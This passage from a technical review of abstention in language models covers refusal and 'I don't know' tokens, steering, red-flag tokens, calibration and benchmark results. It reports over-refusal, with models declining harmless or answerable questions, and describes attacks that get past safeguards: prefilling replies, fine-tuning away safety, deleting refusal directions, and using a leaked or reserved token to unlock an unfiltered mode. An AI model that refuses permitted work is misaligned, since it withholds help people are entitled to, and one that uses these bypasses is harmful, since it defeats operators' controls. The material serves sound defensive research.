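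The mismatch between the token and the text could grow when an operator moves the threshold far from 0.5, because the software then often writes a token to which the model gave a low probability. If the model gives `[refuse]` a probability of 0.7 and the software writes `[respond]`, the request still contains strong evidence for refusing, and the model may still refuse in the text. Anyone who sets an extreme threshold should therefore check the text at that setting.

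The token also made the model more consistent. Jain and colleagues sampled five replies to each query, and the five were either all refusals or all answers on 87% of queries, compared with 81% without the token. So more than one query in eight still received both a refusal and an answer. This can happen because the token is sampled. If `[refuse]` has a probability of 0.3, five independent draws agree only 17% of the time ($0.3^5 + 0.7^5$). With a fixed threshold, the same request would always get the same token, so the choice would vary only when the text didn't follow the token.

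### Prompts, retraining and secret strings

Operators had ways to make a model stricter before refusal tokens existed. The simplest is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. It needs no training and can express conditions that no threshold could, such as declining legal questions from customers in one country. But the operator has to find the right wording by trial and error, and can't set an exact increase in refusals, such as 5%.

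The effect of a system prompt is a matter of degree. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) runs a model on the same request with and without an extreme system prompt that stresses safety, then subtracts one set of next-token probabilities from the other. The difference shows which tokens the prompt makes more likely, mostly words used in refusals. The method uses this difference to reduce over-refusal while the model writes. This turns the prompt's effect into a quantity that can be adjusted, but the software has to compute two distributions for every token, whereas a refusal token's probability only has to be read once, at the start.

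Another line of work trains models to follow written safety policies. According to the overview in *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026), operators can reconfigure such models in plain language without retraining them. The paper's own system, PACT, adds a hierarchy of risk categories with a prescribed response for each. Category tokens serve a similar purpose and give the operator a number, but they can express far less than a written policy.

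Retraining is the most thorough way to change a model's refusal rate, but also the slowest. An operator has to change the mix of examples, fine-tune again and test the result, and two customers with different needs require two models. Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* by training several behaviours into one model. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, write three replies to each of about 11,000 English prompts: a safe and constructive one, an unfiltered one and a flat refusal. They then fine-tuned the same model on all three, pairing each type of reply with its own random string in the system prompt. At run time, the string selects the behaviour.

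Unlike `[refuse]`, these "magic tokens" are instructions that the operator writes and the model follows, so they don't show how the model assessed the request. Si and colleagues suggest that a separate moderation system insert the refusing string when it classifies a request as high-risk. That system then decides whether to refuse, and the model supplies the wording. In its constructive mode, the model did well on safety tests, losing 3.8% under attack compared with an average of 21.5% for other models, according to an evaluation model the group built.

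The unfiltered mode is meant for internal testing, and it is a risk in a model that also serves the public. Si and colleagues rely on keeping the strings secret on the server. Reserved tokens also need protection, because any user who can start a reply with `[respond]` can override the operator's threshold.

### Steering the activations

Activation steering, which Lim and colleagues used to produce the two kinds of refusal, also works without retraining. During generation, the software replaces the activation $x$ at some layer with $x + \alpha r$, where $r$ is a refusal direction. The strength $\alpha$ can be adjusted, much like a threshold.

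In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, strengthening a direction for one refusal reason did not work like a category token, because it raised other refusals too. The researchers tested eleven directions on 200 requests that included equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones, and strengthening any direction made the model refuse more of both. Even a direction computed from incomplete requests raised refusals of dangerous ones, and all eleven had much the same effect. Removing a direction was more selective. When the researchers removed the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but between 30% and 50% of the refusals in CoCoNot's four non-safety categories remained.

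The directions did change how the model refused. Khindkar and Povarova added a direction computed from harmful requests while Gemma was declining questions about its own instructions. The rate of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, and Gemma still refused in more than 80% of cases. A random direction of the same size had no such effect. The test used only ten requests, but the shift appeared in all ten.

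In another experiment, they switched on internal features associated with harmful requests while the model answered harmless questions. It refused 8 of 50, and told someone who wanted to learn Spanish that "Learning a language is a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor." Steering can thus produce a refusal whose stated reason comes from the intervention rather than the request, which would mislead a reader about why the model declined.

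Other results suggest that steering is imprecise for some kinds of refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) combined up to five directions on two small open models and still could not fully capture refusals outside safety. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, from the research group EleutherAI, found that steering hurt performance even on inputs with no apparent connection to refusal, and concludes that the features behind refusal may be entangled with a model's general abilities. Setting a threshold on `[refuse]` avoids this particular problem because it changes one token and leaves the activations alone. Its drawback is the fine-tuning needed beforehand to introduce the token.

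Refusal tokens may also make steering work better. In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a separable direction for each refusal category in the Llama-3 model that already had category tokens, and built steering vectors from these directions. A small probe reads each request and decides whether to steer towards refusal or away from it. On several benchmarks this increased refusals of harmful requests and reduced refusals of harmless ones. The dial in the eleven-direction study could not do both, but it had no probe. Some of the improvement must come from the probe rather than the tokens, because the probe sorts the requests before any steering.

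That paper is the most direct follow-up to the original work, and the two share an author, Ashwinee Panda. It extends the method but does not repeat the threshold experiments on a new model. Davidov and colleagues gave their tokens a different task, so the control results still come largely from one 8-billion-parameter model and one benchmark.

Steering and refusal tokens both need examples that someone has labelled as refusals or answers. *Refusal Steering* (2025) argues that matching phrases such as "I'm sorry" no longer works for labelling replies on politically sensitive topics, because some recent reasoning models respond with government propaganda or try to persuade the user of another account of events. The paper instead uses a language model as a judge. If a developer labelled those replies `[respond]`, the resulting token would indicate no refusal in the cases an auditor would most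 want to know about.

### Flagging harm as the model writes it

A token at the start of a reply records a decision made before the model has written anything. An attacker can exploit this on some services by supplying the first words of the model's reply, a technique called prefilling. If the reply already begins with "Sure, here are the steps", the model is past the point where it would have written `[refuse]` and will often continue.

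Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, train a model to produce a reserved token at any point in a harmful reply. They insert the flag at a random position $i$ in harmful text, usually near the beginning, and minimise

$$L = -\alpha_1 \sum_{k \le j \le i} \log \pi(\text{flag} \mid \hat{x}, \hat{y}_{<j}) + \alpha_2 D_{\text{after}} + \alpha_3 D_{\text{benign}}.$$

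Here $\hat{x}$ is a harmful request, $\hat{y}_{<j}$ is the reply up to position $j$, and $k$ is the earliest position at which a flag may appear. The first term raises the flag's probability at every position from $k$ to $i$. The other two measure how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's, after a flag and on harmless conversations. Training keeps both small, so the model learns to label harmful text and otherwise write as before.

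A model that has raised the red flag continues with the dangerous answer, so the service provider has to detect the flag and stop the reply before the user sees it. `[refuse]` signals what the model is about to do, whereas the red flag classifies what it is writing. The flag can therefore back up ordinary safety training, since it may still appear if an attack defeats the model's refusal.

Xhonneux and colleagues found it simpler to monitor the flag token's probability than to wait for the token to appear. They set the alarm threshold at 0.001 for two of their three small models and 0.01 for the third. In the first two models, a probability just above 0.001 triggers the alarm, but sampling would produce the token only about once in a thousand tries, so a program that searched the text for it would miss most such cases.

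The test had 159 harmful requests and as many harmless ones, and either a refusal or a flag counted as a successful defence. The flagged models stopped nearly all attacks that prefilled the response or asked up to 16 times, and they did about as well as the original models on standard ability tests. The flag still worked in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens, although the models were trained only on single exchanges. An attack that deletes the refusal direction from the activations failed against Llama 3.2 but succeeded against Mistral and Phi-3.5. However, an attacker who can do that has the model's weights and could ignore a flag anyway.

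Xhonneux and colleagues also trained a version with the flag fixed at the first position of the reply, as in the work of Jain and colleagues but placed before harmful answers instead of refusals. This version did almost as well on these attacks. Flags at flexible positions showed a clear advantage only in a harder test, where the attacker first fine-tuned the model on about 100 harmful examples. The defenders had stored their training as a separate add-on to the weights and reapplied it after the attack. With flexible positions, the restored model caught many more harmful replies at the same rate of false alarms. Xhonneux and colleagues say they lacked the resources to explore the method's many settings properly.

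### Marking harmful text during pretraining

Developers add both kinds of token after the model has learned from a vast amount of text, some of it harmful. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harmfulness tag during pretraining instead. A classifier scores the pretraining text, and the software inserts the tag only into passages classified as unsafe, at random positions amounting to 5% of the passage's length. The method keeps unsafe text in the training data. A model pretrained only on the safest material was easier to attack, giving harmful replies in 43.8% of attempts, compared with 38.8% for a model pretrained on unfiltered data.

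The tag takes effect through a procedure called Safe Beam Search. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations at each step and extends the most probable ones. The safe version also computes the probability that the tag would come next after each candidate, discards the half with the highest values, and keeps the most probable of the rest. Because it has no threshold, it discards half of the candidates even when the topic is harmless, and it still keeps some if every candidate is dangerous. It never declines anything, so an operator who wants to know whether the model classified a request as harmful would have to read the tag's probability separately.

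Maini and colleagues tested how well the training lasts by fine-tuning their 1.7-billion-parameter models on harmless school mathematics, which is known to weaken safety training. Afterwards, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time when the tag had been part of pretraining, and about 30% when developers had added it only during fine-tuning. They conclude that tags added late are brittle, and name the methods of Jain and Xhonneux as examples.

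The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of timing. The 8% matches the result for the full programme, which also rewrites unsafe text with explanations and adds refusals and moral lessons to the pretraining data. Those measures alone had cut successful attacks from 38.8% to 20.0%, and the model tagged only in fine-tuning had standard pretraining without them. The experiment also doesn't measure how an operator's control over refusals changes, so it suggests a risk for the other two methods but doesn't test them. A developer who fine-tunes a model after adding `[refuse]`, even for an unrelated purpose, would be wise to choose the threshold again.

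The best time to start safety measures during pretraining depends on how the model will generate text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied the starting point for the same set of measures. Starting in the middle of pretraining gave the safest models with ordinary generation, while starting at the beginning was best with Safe Beam Search. An earlier start may help because the search relies on the tag's probability at every step, and the model has longer to associate the tag with harmful text. However, the study shifted all the measures together, so it doesn't isolate the tag's effect.

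## How does an "I don't know" token compare with training a model to say the words?

Developers can reuse one list of dangerous requests for every model to which they add a refusal token, but the questions a model gets wrong vary from one model to another. To train a model for epistemic abstention, developers therefore have to find out what that particular model doesn't know, then train it to respond in those cases with either a reserved token or ordinary words.

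### An `[IDK]` token learned from ordinary text

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, who created the `[IDK]` token in *I Don't Know*, find the gaps by looking at the model's errors in predicting text. Their method, IDK-tuning, continues pretraining on about a billion tokens of general text and needs no questions or labels. At each position, the token that actually comes next is the gold token. Ordinary training sets a target of 1 for the gold token and 0 for all others. IDK-tuning uses the target

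$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{gold}} + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{IDK}}, \qquad \lambda = \Pi\left(1 - \frac{p(\text{gold})}{\max_i p(i)}\right).$$

This $\lambda$ is an uncertainty factor, unrelated to the penalty in Chow's rule. $\Pi$ caps the share of the target that can move to `[IDK]`, and Cohen and colleagues set it to 0.5. Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of France", and the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to "France" and 0.5 to "Germany". Then $\lambda = 0.5 \times (1 - 0.2/0.5) = 0.3$, so the target is 0.7 on "France" and 0.3 on `[IDK]`. With the cap at 0.5, `[IDK]` never gets a larger share than the gold token, and the model keeps learning the right answer.

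If "France" is already the most probable token, $\lambda$ is 0 and the loss gains a penalty for needless abstention, $-\log(1 - p(\text{IDK}))$. The penalty is 0.11 when `[IDK]` has a probability of 0.1, and 0.69 when it has a probability of 0.5. Without the cap and the penalty, the model learned to always put most of its probability on `[IDK]`.

General text is a rough source of examples, because many words are hard to predict for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. A model that fails to guess a novelist's next adjective is trained towards `[IDK]` in the same way as one that doesn't know a capital city. Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting the method to words such as names. When they tested the tuned model on summaries, they made the software ignore `[IDK]`, because the token was likely to appear somewhere in a long text. The summaries were then almost as good as before, but the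 token gave no information about them.

### What the token gained and lost

The largest model in the experiments was Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023. It had to complete each sentence with a fact or output `[IDK]`. Precision is the share of attempted completions that were correct, and recall is the share of all sentences that the model completed correctly. All figures are percentages.

| Method | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | TriviaQA F1 | PopQA precision | PopQA recall | PopQA F1 |
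|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Confidence threshold | 70.4 | 41.1 | 51.9 | 64.6 | 20.6 | 31.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 68.5 | 52.5 | 59.4 | 68.7 | 20.4 | 31.5 |
| IDK-tuning | 72.5 | 52.0 | 60.6 | 78.1 | 20.5 | 32.5 |

On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, these figures amount to 520 right answers both before and after tuning, while wrong answers fall from 480 to about 197. On PopQA, wrong answers fall from 645 to about 57, but right answers also fall, from 355 to 205. F1 drops slightly as a result, so the tuned model looks worse on that measure. Chow's scoring would usually favor the tuned model, which scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the credit for a right one.

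Cohen and colleagues also trained Mistral on the same text with the ordinary loss, and its scores hardly changed, so the improvement came from the new objective and not from facts in the text.

Semantic entropy needs neither a new token nor training. In the version tested here, the software samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and accepts an answer only if one group contains more than half of the samples. Across five datasets, its F1 was only 0.3 to 1.7 points below that of IDK-tuning. The main practical difference is that sampling multiplies the computation for every question, whereas `[IDK]` appears in a single reply. An operator with modest traffic might reasonably accept the extra computation to avoid training.

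The method failed on the two smallest models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, and their recall collapsed. Their predictions spread out over the whole vocabulary, so this was not abstention collapse. At the worst point, the 160-million-parameter model predicted no tokens correctly. The new token's initial probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss very large, and therefore the changes to the model too. With 410 million parameters, the initial probability was still below five in a billion, but that was enough to keep training stable. Cohen and colleagues think a better starting value for the token could prevent the failure.

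Models sometimes declined in words even when a token was available. Among 200 incorrect completions from the tuned Mistral, 16% contained text such as "unknown" or "mystery". The scoring counts these as errors, and a program that checked only for `[IDK]` would store "unknown" as an answer.

### Teaching a model the words

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had each model answer its training questions once, then split the questions by whether the answer was right. They built two kinds of training data from the split. For example, suppose a model guessed New York for "Where was Blaine Willenborg born?", when the right answer is Miami. In the padded data, the reply is "Miami", followed by a standard question about whether the model is sure and the words "I am unsure". In the replacement data, the whole reply is one of 16 phrases, such as "It is not known".

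Both versions taught models to refuse. On three sets of unanswerable questions, LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, refused 96% to 98% of the questions with padding and 99% to 100% with replacement. After ordinary fine-tuning, it refused 2% to 12%. But these sets contain no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

The drawback is that the model also gives fewer right answers to ordinary factual questions. Zhang and colleagues tested the replacement version on subjects that were not in its training data. It answered 30% of the questions and got 76% of those right, while the model with ordinary fine-tuning answered all of them and got 42% right. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from 582 to 72, and right answers fell from 418 to 230. The smaller LLaMA-7B declined too many exam questions, answering fewer than one in ten even in subjects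 it had trained on.

Zhang and colleagues prefer padding, which keeps the right answers in the training data and lets the model give an answer and mark it as uncertain. Because the certainty phrase always comes in the same place, software can also read it much as it would a reserved token, by supplying "I am" and comparing the probabilities of "sure" and "unsure". *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) includes R-Tuning in its comparisons and counts "unsure" as an abstention.

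*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a model on examples that give "I don't know" as the reply to questions it can't answer. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses preference learning on several candidate replies to each question to teach the model when to prefer "I don't know". *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) retrains R-Tuning and a preference method on 656 factual questions, which allows a comparison on more recent models.

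R-Tuning was the weakest method on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Qwen3-8B it had the best F1 on two datasets. Preference learning made Llama abstain too much. On one dataset its accuracy was 69.6%, while the other methods all exceeded 87%. Each result comes from a single training run, but the reversal between the two base models is a reason not to call any of these methods the best.

The recipes also use different tests for whether a model knows an answer. Pan and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and taught "I don't know" only if all of them were wrong. If a model has a 1% chance of answering correctly, this test will classify the question as known about 92% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{256}$). R-Tuning, which checks a single answer, would do so 1% of the time. The developer sets the threshold while preparing the data, so an operator who wants a different one has to retrain the model or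 find a confidence signal elsewhere.

### How often models decline in words

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models abstain without special training for it. It combines 20 datasets, with over 35,000 questions in total, and groups them into six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. Any reply that avoids a definite answer counts as an abstention, including one that asks for clarification. A language model classifies the replies, and it matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

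The models dated from 2024 and early 2025. The share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained (recall) ranged from nearly 100% on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Size made little difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped, without causing many more needless abstentions.

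Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and found that training for reasoning had reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics. Giving one of them more tokens for reasoning raised its accuracy but didn't improve its abstention. The reasoning often mentioned uncertainty, but the final answer was still definite.

They also followed one series of models, Tülu 3, through its stages of training. Fine-tuning on examples and then on preferences improved abstention in most scenarios but reduced it on questions with missing context, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then lowered abstention again.

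The site Wizwand lists more recent scores for parts of the benchmark, on its page *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* and its pages for FreshQA, QAQA, BBQ and Known Unknowns. The results date from May 2026 and apparently come from Pan and colleagues' tests. The figures are F1 scores for abstention, in per cent. The last column shows Pan and colleagues' own model, which they trained with rewards for well-judged abstention.

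| Dataset | Reason to abstain | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 | Trained Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP | Unsolvable mathematics | 80.9 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 72.3 |
| FreshQA | Outdated information | 48.8 | 75.2 | 32.8 | 68.4 |
| QAQA | Questionable assumptions | 66.0 | 66.7 | 75.8 | 65.9 |
| BBQ | Missing context | 86.0 | 87.9 | 97.0 | 87.5 |
| Known Unknowns | Unknown answers | 93.6 | 93.9 | 84.4 | 95.8 |

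On the mathematics problems, the three commercial models never abstained on a solvable problem, but they answered about a third of the unsolvable ones. The small trained model is close behind them on most datasets, which fits the earlier finding that size matters little. Judging by the percentages, each dataset probably contributed only 23 to 56 unanswerable questions, so one or two replies could account for a gap of a few percentage points.

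The large differences on FreshQA may partly reflect outdated labels. Kirichenko and colleagues counted a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed since the latest training cut-off among the models they tested. A newer model such as Gemini 3 may have learned the new answers, so unless someone updated the labels, some of its apparent failures to abstain could be correct answers.

The benchmark's overall average also has problems. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports that removing two subsets, which it describes as contaminated, raised F1 by 3 to 9 points for the 14-billion-parameter models it tested. One of those subsets was MediQ, so the most alarming result in the original paper may partly reflect bad data.

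The evidence on the newest models comes from other tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models, publishes an index of factual reliability that runs from −100 to 100. The index penalises wrong answers and scores abstentions above them, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. The top score in the original paper was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54. This rise doesn't measure progress in abstention alone, because part of it must come from models knowing more, and the version of the test may also have changed.

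Some recent models abstain far too often. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, with an option to abstain. Even when the right answer was among the choices, ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time, while ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never did. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The 2025 complaint that models answer when they shouldn't no longer applies to every leading model, but many still don't adjust well to whether the right answer is available.

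### Which training examples shape abstention

Tülu's results suggest that ordinary training data affect abstention even when nobody designed them to. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, traced this effect to individual examples. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more. For an example $z$ with training loss $\mathcal{L}(z)$, the influence on a behaviour $f$ is

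$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z),$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and $H$ describes the curvature of the total training loss. Here $f$ measures how probable the model finds abstaining replies to 300 held-out questions, most of which have unknown answers or false premises. A positive score predicts that more weight on the example would make the model abstain more.

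Luo and colleagues ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples this way and took 1,600 from each end. Many of the examples at both ends involved something unanswerable. In one with a positive score, the prompt was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply was a refusal on the grounds that she is fictional. In one with a negative score, the prompt was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the reply was a vague comparison.

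Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Replacing their replies with an "I don't know" phrase worked much better. For OLMo2-7B, an open model, Luo and colleagues report these results after retraining:

| Replies changed to "I don't know" | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 77.0% |
| 1,600 random examples | 50.2% | 72.7% |
| 1,600 with the most positive influence | 59.7% | 70.7% |
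| 1,600 with the most negative influence | 63.3% | 67.7% |

The fall in precision means that more of the abstentions were unnecessary. But changing the replies to the most negative examples had about five times the effect on recall of changing the same number of random ones. Luo and colleagues also changed replies to "I don't know" for the examples that looked most unanswerable according to the model's activations. This added little, probably because many of those replies already abstained. A developer may therefore gain more from correcting replies that answer doubtful questions than from adding more obviously impossible questions.

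### Why the lesson often fails to transfer

Luo and colleagues' models improved most on unknown answers and false premises, the scenarios used to choose the examples. On questions with missing context, the chosen examples did not consistently do better than random ones. "I don't know" is the right reply in all these cases, but a model needs different evidence to recognise each. It has to detect a gap in the prompt when context is missing, whereas a question about an obscure person's birthplace looks normal, so the model has to assess its own memory.

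A threshold for abstaining that is learned on one dataset may also be wrong for another. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained a small classifier on a frozen model's internal state, with "cannot answer" as one possible output, and then tested it on other datasets. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one classifier caught only 8% of the unanswerable cases in a new dataset. Another, trained on different data, rejected 70% to 91% of the questions it could have answered. Both failures disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter model. Even then, the transferred classifier was right on 68.2% of cases in one test, compared with 70.2% for the untouched model when its prompt gave it the option of not answering. These classifiers had a structured output, so poor transfer is not limited to models trained to say "I don't know."

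*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so. Sometimes, then, a model only has to act on what it already recognises. Li and Gu, whose training on a single arithmetic problem raised abstention so sharply, made use of this. Their problem asks for the cost of a payphone call but leaves out the initial rate. The teacher is a copy of the model instructed to abstain when information is missing, and the model learns to match it without the instruction.

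Abstention on graduate-level science questions nearly tripled, to 72.5% for the four-billion-parameter model. The improvement disappeared when Li and Gu trained on a version with the missing rate restored. Training on short, non-mathematical prompts with missing information also increased abstention, so the model had learned something more general than a rule about telephone bills.

This is the best evidence that abstention can transfer between subjects. But AbstentionBench makes its unanswerable science questions by deleting context, so they have the same kind of fault as the payphone problem and the untranscribed support ticket. A model trained this way might well leave the customer's mood blank. The result doesn't show whether it would also abstain when asked for the release date of the customer's phone, if it had never learned that date.

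### Comparing the two forms

None of these studies trains both a token and a phrase on the same data. IDK-tuning used Mistral and general text, while R-Tuning used earlier models and labelled questions. Cohen and colleagues did not compare their token with a model trained to say "I don't know". R-Tuning comes closest because its two versions start from the same questions, but both use words and differ in whether the phrase follows the answer or replaces it.

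The results show that either form can make a model withhold many wrong answers, but can also make it withhold right ones. They don't show which form withholds fewer right answers or which transfers better. The 78% precision of IDK-tuning on PopQA isn't comparable with the 76% of R-Tuning on other questions, because the models, the questions and the share answered all differ.

Training a model to say "I don't know" may take fewer examples than training it to use a new token, because the words already have a meaning from pretraining while the token starts with random values. Li and Gu's success with one problem is only indirect support for this. Software can recognise a token by its fixed form, but it can also recognise "I am unsure" in a fixed position. Part of the token's apparent advantage may therefore come from always using the same signal in the same place.

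Luo and colleagues' set-up would be a good basis for a direct test. A developer could make three copies of the same 1,600 examples, replacing the replies with `[IDK]` in the first, one fixed phrase in the second and varied phrases in the third. The developer would train the same base model on each copy, using the same schedule, and compare error rates at equal coverage on both familiar and new kinds of unanswerable question. The difference between the first two models would show whether the new token itself matters, and the difference between the last two would show the effect of fixed wording.

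## What does the probability of an abstention token measure?

When the serving software reads a probability of 0.7 for `[refuse]` or `[IDK]`, an operator may interpret it as a 70% chance that declining is right. That interpretation assumes the probability is calibrated, which depends on what one compares it with.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error, which *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) sets out for question answering. An evaluator sorts $N$ predictions into bins of similar probability. For each bin $B_m$, the evaluator takes the gap between the average probability and the observed frequency, then averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

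$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{freq}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

In an invented example, a model fills in the mood field on 20 tickets, and a person then checks which tickets lacked evidence of mood.

| Tickets in bin | Average probability of `insufficient_evidence` | Tickets that lacked evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 2 (0.20) | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 3 (0.60) | 0.10 |
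| 5 | 0.90 | 3 (0.60) | 0.30 |

The error is $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.15$.

A probability can have a low error and still not be useful. Eight of the 20 tickets lacked evidence, so a model that gave every ticket a probability of 0.4 would have zero error but couldn't distinguish those eight from the rest. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about any constant guess at the base rate. Binning can also hide mistakes, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves. If half the tickets in a bin have a probability of 0.4 and a true rate of 0.6, and the other half have a probability of 0.6 and a true rate of 0.4, the two gaps cancel and the bin shows zero error.

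A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant $\tau$ before the softmax. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found this simple method surprisingly effective. With two possible tokens, $\tau = 2$ takes the square root of the odds, so 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1). Ranking requests by this probability gives the same order before and after scaling.

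### Three things the probability could match

If a model gives `[IDK]` a probability of 0.3 on each of 100 questions (another invented example) and the software samples from the model's probabilities, the token will appear about 30 times. A reader may count 40 refusals, because ten more replies decline in words. If the developer bans the token and forces an answer to every question, 70 answers may be wrong. In that case, 0.3 is an accurate estimate of how often the token appears, but it is somewhat too low for the refusal rate and far too low for the error rate under forced answering.

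Chow's rule uses the chance of an error. An operator who mistakes 0.3 for that chance will assume a 0.7 chance of being right and, at $\lambda = 1$, answer all 100 questions. With 30 right and 70 wrong, the score is −40, while abstaining on all of them would have scored 0.

Jain and colleagues measured the calibration of their single `[refuse]` token in three ways, before and after temperature scaling with $\tau = 2$.

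| Measure | What they compared with the probability | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token level | How often the token appeared | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Response level | How often the reply was a refusal | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Adjusted | Refusals, after rescaling the probabilities to the model's lowest and highest refusal rates | 0.13 | 0.08 |

None of these is about wrong answers. The first concerns the token and the other two concern the text.

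The token-level error of 0.12 is larger than expected, because plain sampling makes a token appear as often as its probability indicates. Software that always picks the likelier token would write a token whose probability is 0.7 every time, an error of 0.3. The 0.12 may therefore come from the sampling settings rather than the model.

The response-level error of 0.27 is harder to explain. In the count of mismatches, the text contradicted the token in only about 5% of replies, which could raise the token-level error to only about 0.17. Jain and colleagues mention floor and ceiling effects at extreme thresholds, so the response-level calculation probably includes settings at which the software forces a token to which the model gives a low probability. If so, the text contradicts the token more often at those settings, and the refusal rate may not match the probabilities when an operator sets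 an extreme threshold.

The adjusted measure accounts for refusals that the token doesn't control. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, the model refused 90.5% of the unsafe ones with the token available and still refused 63.5% with it switched off. For example, if a model's refusal rate can only vary between 0.30 and 0.95, the adjustment turns a token probability of 0.2 into $0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.65 = 0.43$. The adjusted error of 0.08 is the most favorable result, but an operator can rely on it only after measuring the range of the model's refusal rate.

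For safety refusals, the relevant question is how often refusing was the right decision, and Jain and colleagues' calibration errors don't measure that either.

### Training a token on correctness

Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, aimed their tokens at correctness directly. They had a model answer its training questions, then added a "confident" token after each right answer and an "unconfident" token after each wrong one. The loss skips the text of the wrong answers, so that the model learns to label them without learning to repeat them. The score is

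$$c = \frac{P(\text{confident})}{P(\text{confident}) + P(\text{unconfident})}.$$

The model generates these tokens after the answer, so it can take the answer into account, whereas it has to generate `[refuse]` first. On four datasets, using the score to choose which questions to send to a larger model worked better than using stated confidence or the answer's own probability.

Even so, $c$ need not equal the chance of being right, because Chuang and colleagues keep only an adjustable share of the wrong answers in the training data. If they keep half, questions that the model gets right 50% of the time appear with twice as many "confident" labels as "unconfident" ones, which trains $c$ towards 0.67. This does no harm in their experiments, which choose thresholds by rank, but it would mislead an operator who puts $c$ into Chow's rule.

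Recalibration can correct such a distortion if someone has graded enough answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked open models whether their own answers were correct and read the probability of "yes". For OLMo 3 7B, Moon set the threshold at 0.75 and deducted three times as many points for a wrong answer as a right one earned. With the raw probability, the model lost 0.89 points per question. Recalibrating on 100 graded questions reduced the loss to 0.04, and recalibrating on 200 raised the score just above zero.

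The correction also depends on the questions used to fit it. Across 12 versions of small open models, Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. At a threshold of 0.75, the models did worse than if they had never answered. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They trained an add-on to judge the model's answers, which raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among answered questions from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, the same system scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

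Moon tested prompts that state the threshold and leave the model to apply it, and found that the models hardly responded to the number. When the prompt included a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain", raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without that line, the models abstained slightly less at the stricter threshold. Adding the line had a much larger effect, raising abstention from 20% to 91%.

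### Impossible probabilities in learning to defer

The $K+1$ loss of Mozannar and Sontag produces a different distortion. For the untranscribed ticket, the ideal deferral output was 0.49 although the agent was right 95% of the time. If $q$ is the expert's accuracy on an input, the ideal output is $p_\perp = q/(1+q)$, so one can recover the accuracy from

$$q = \frac{p_\perp}{1-p_\perp}.$$

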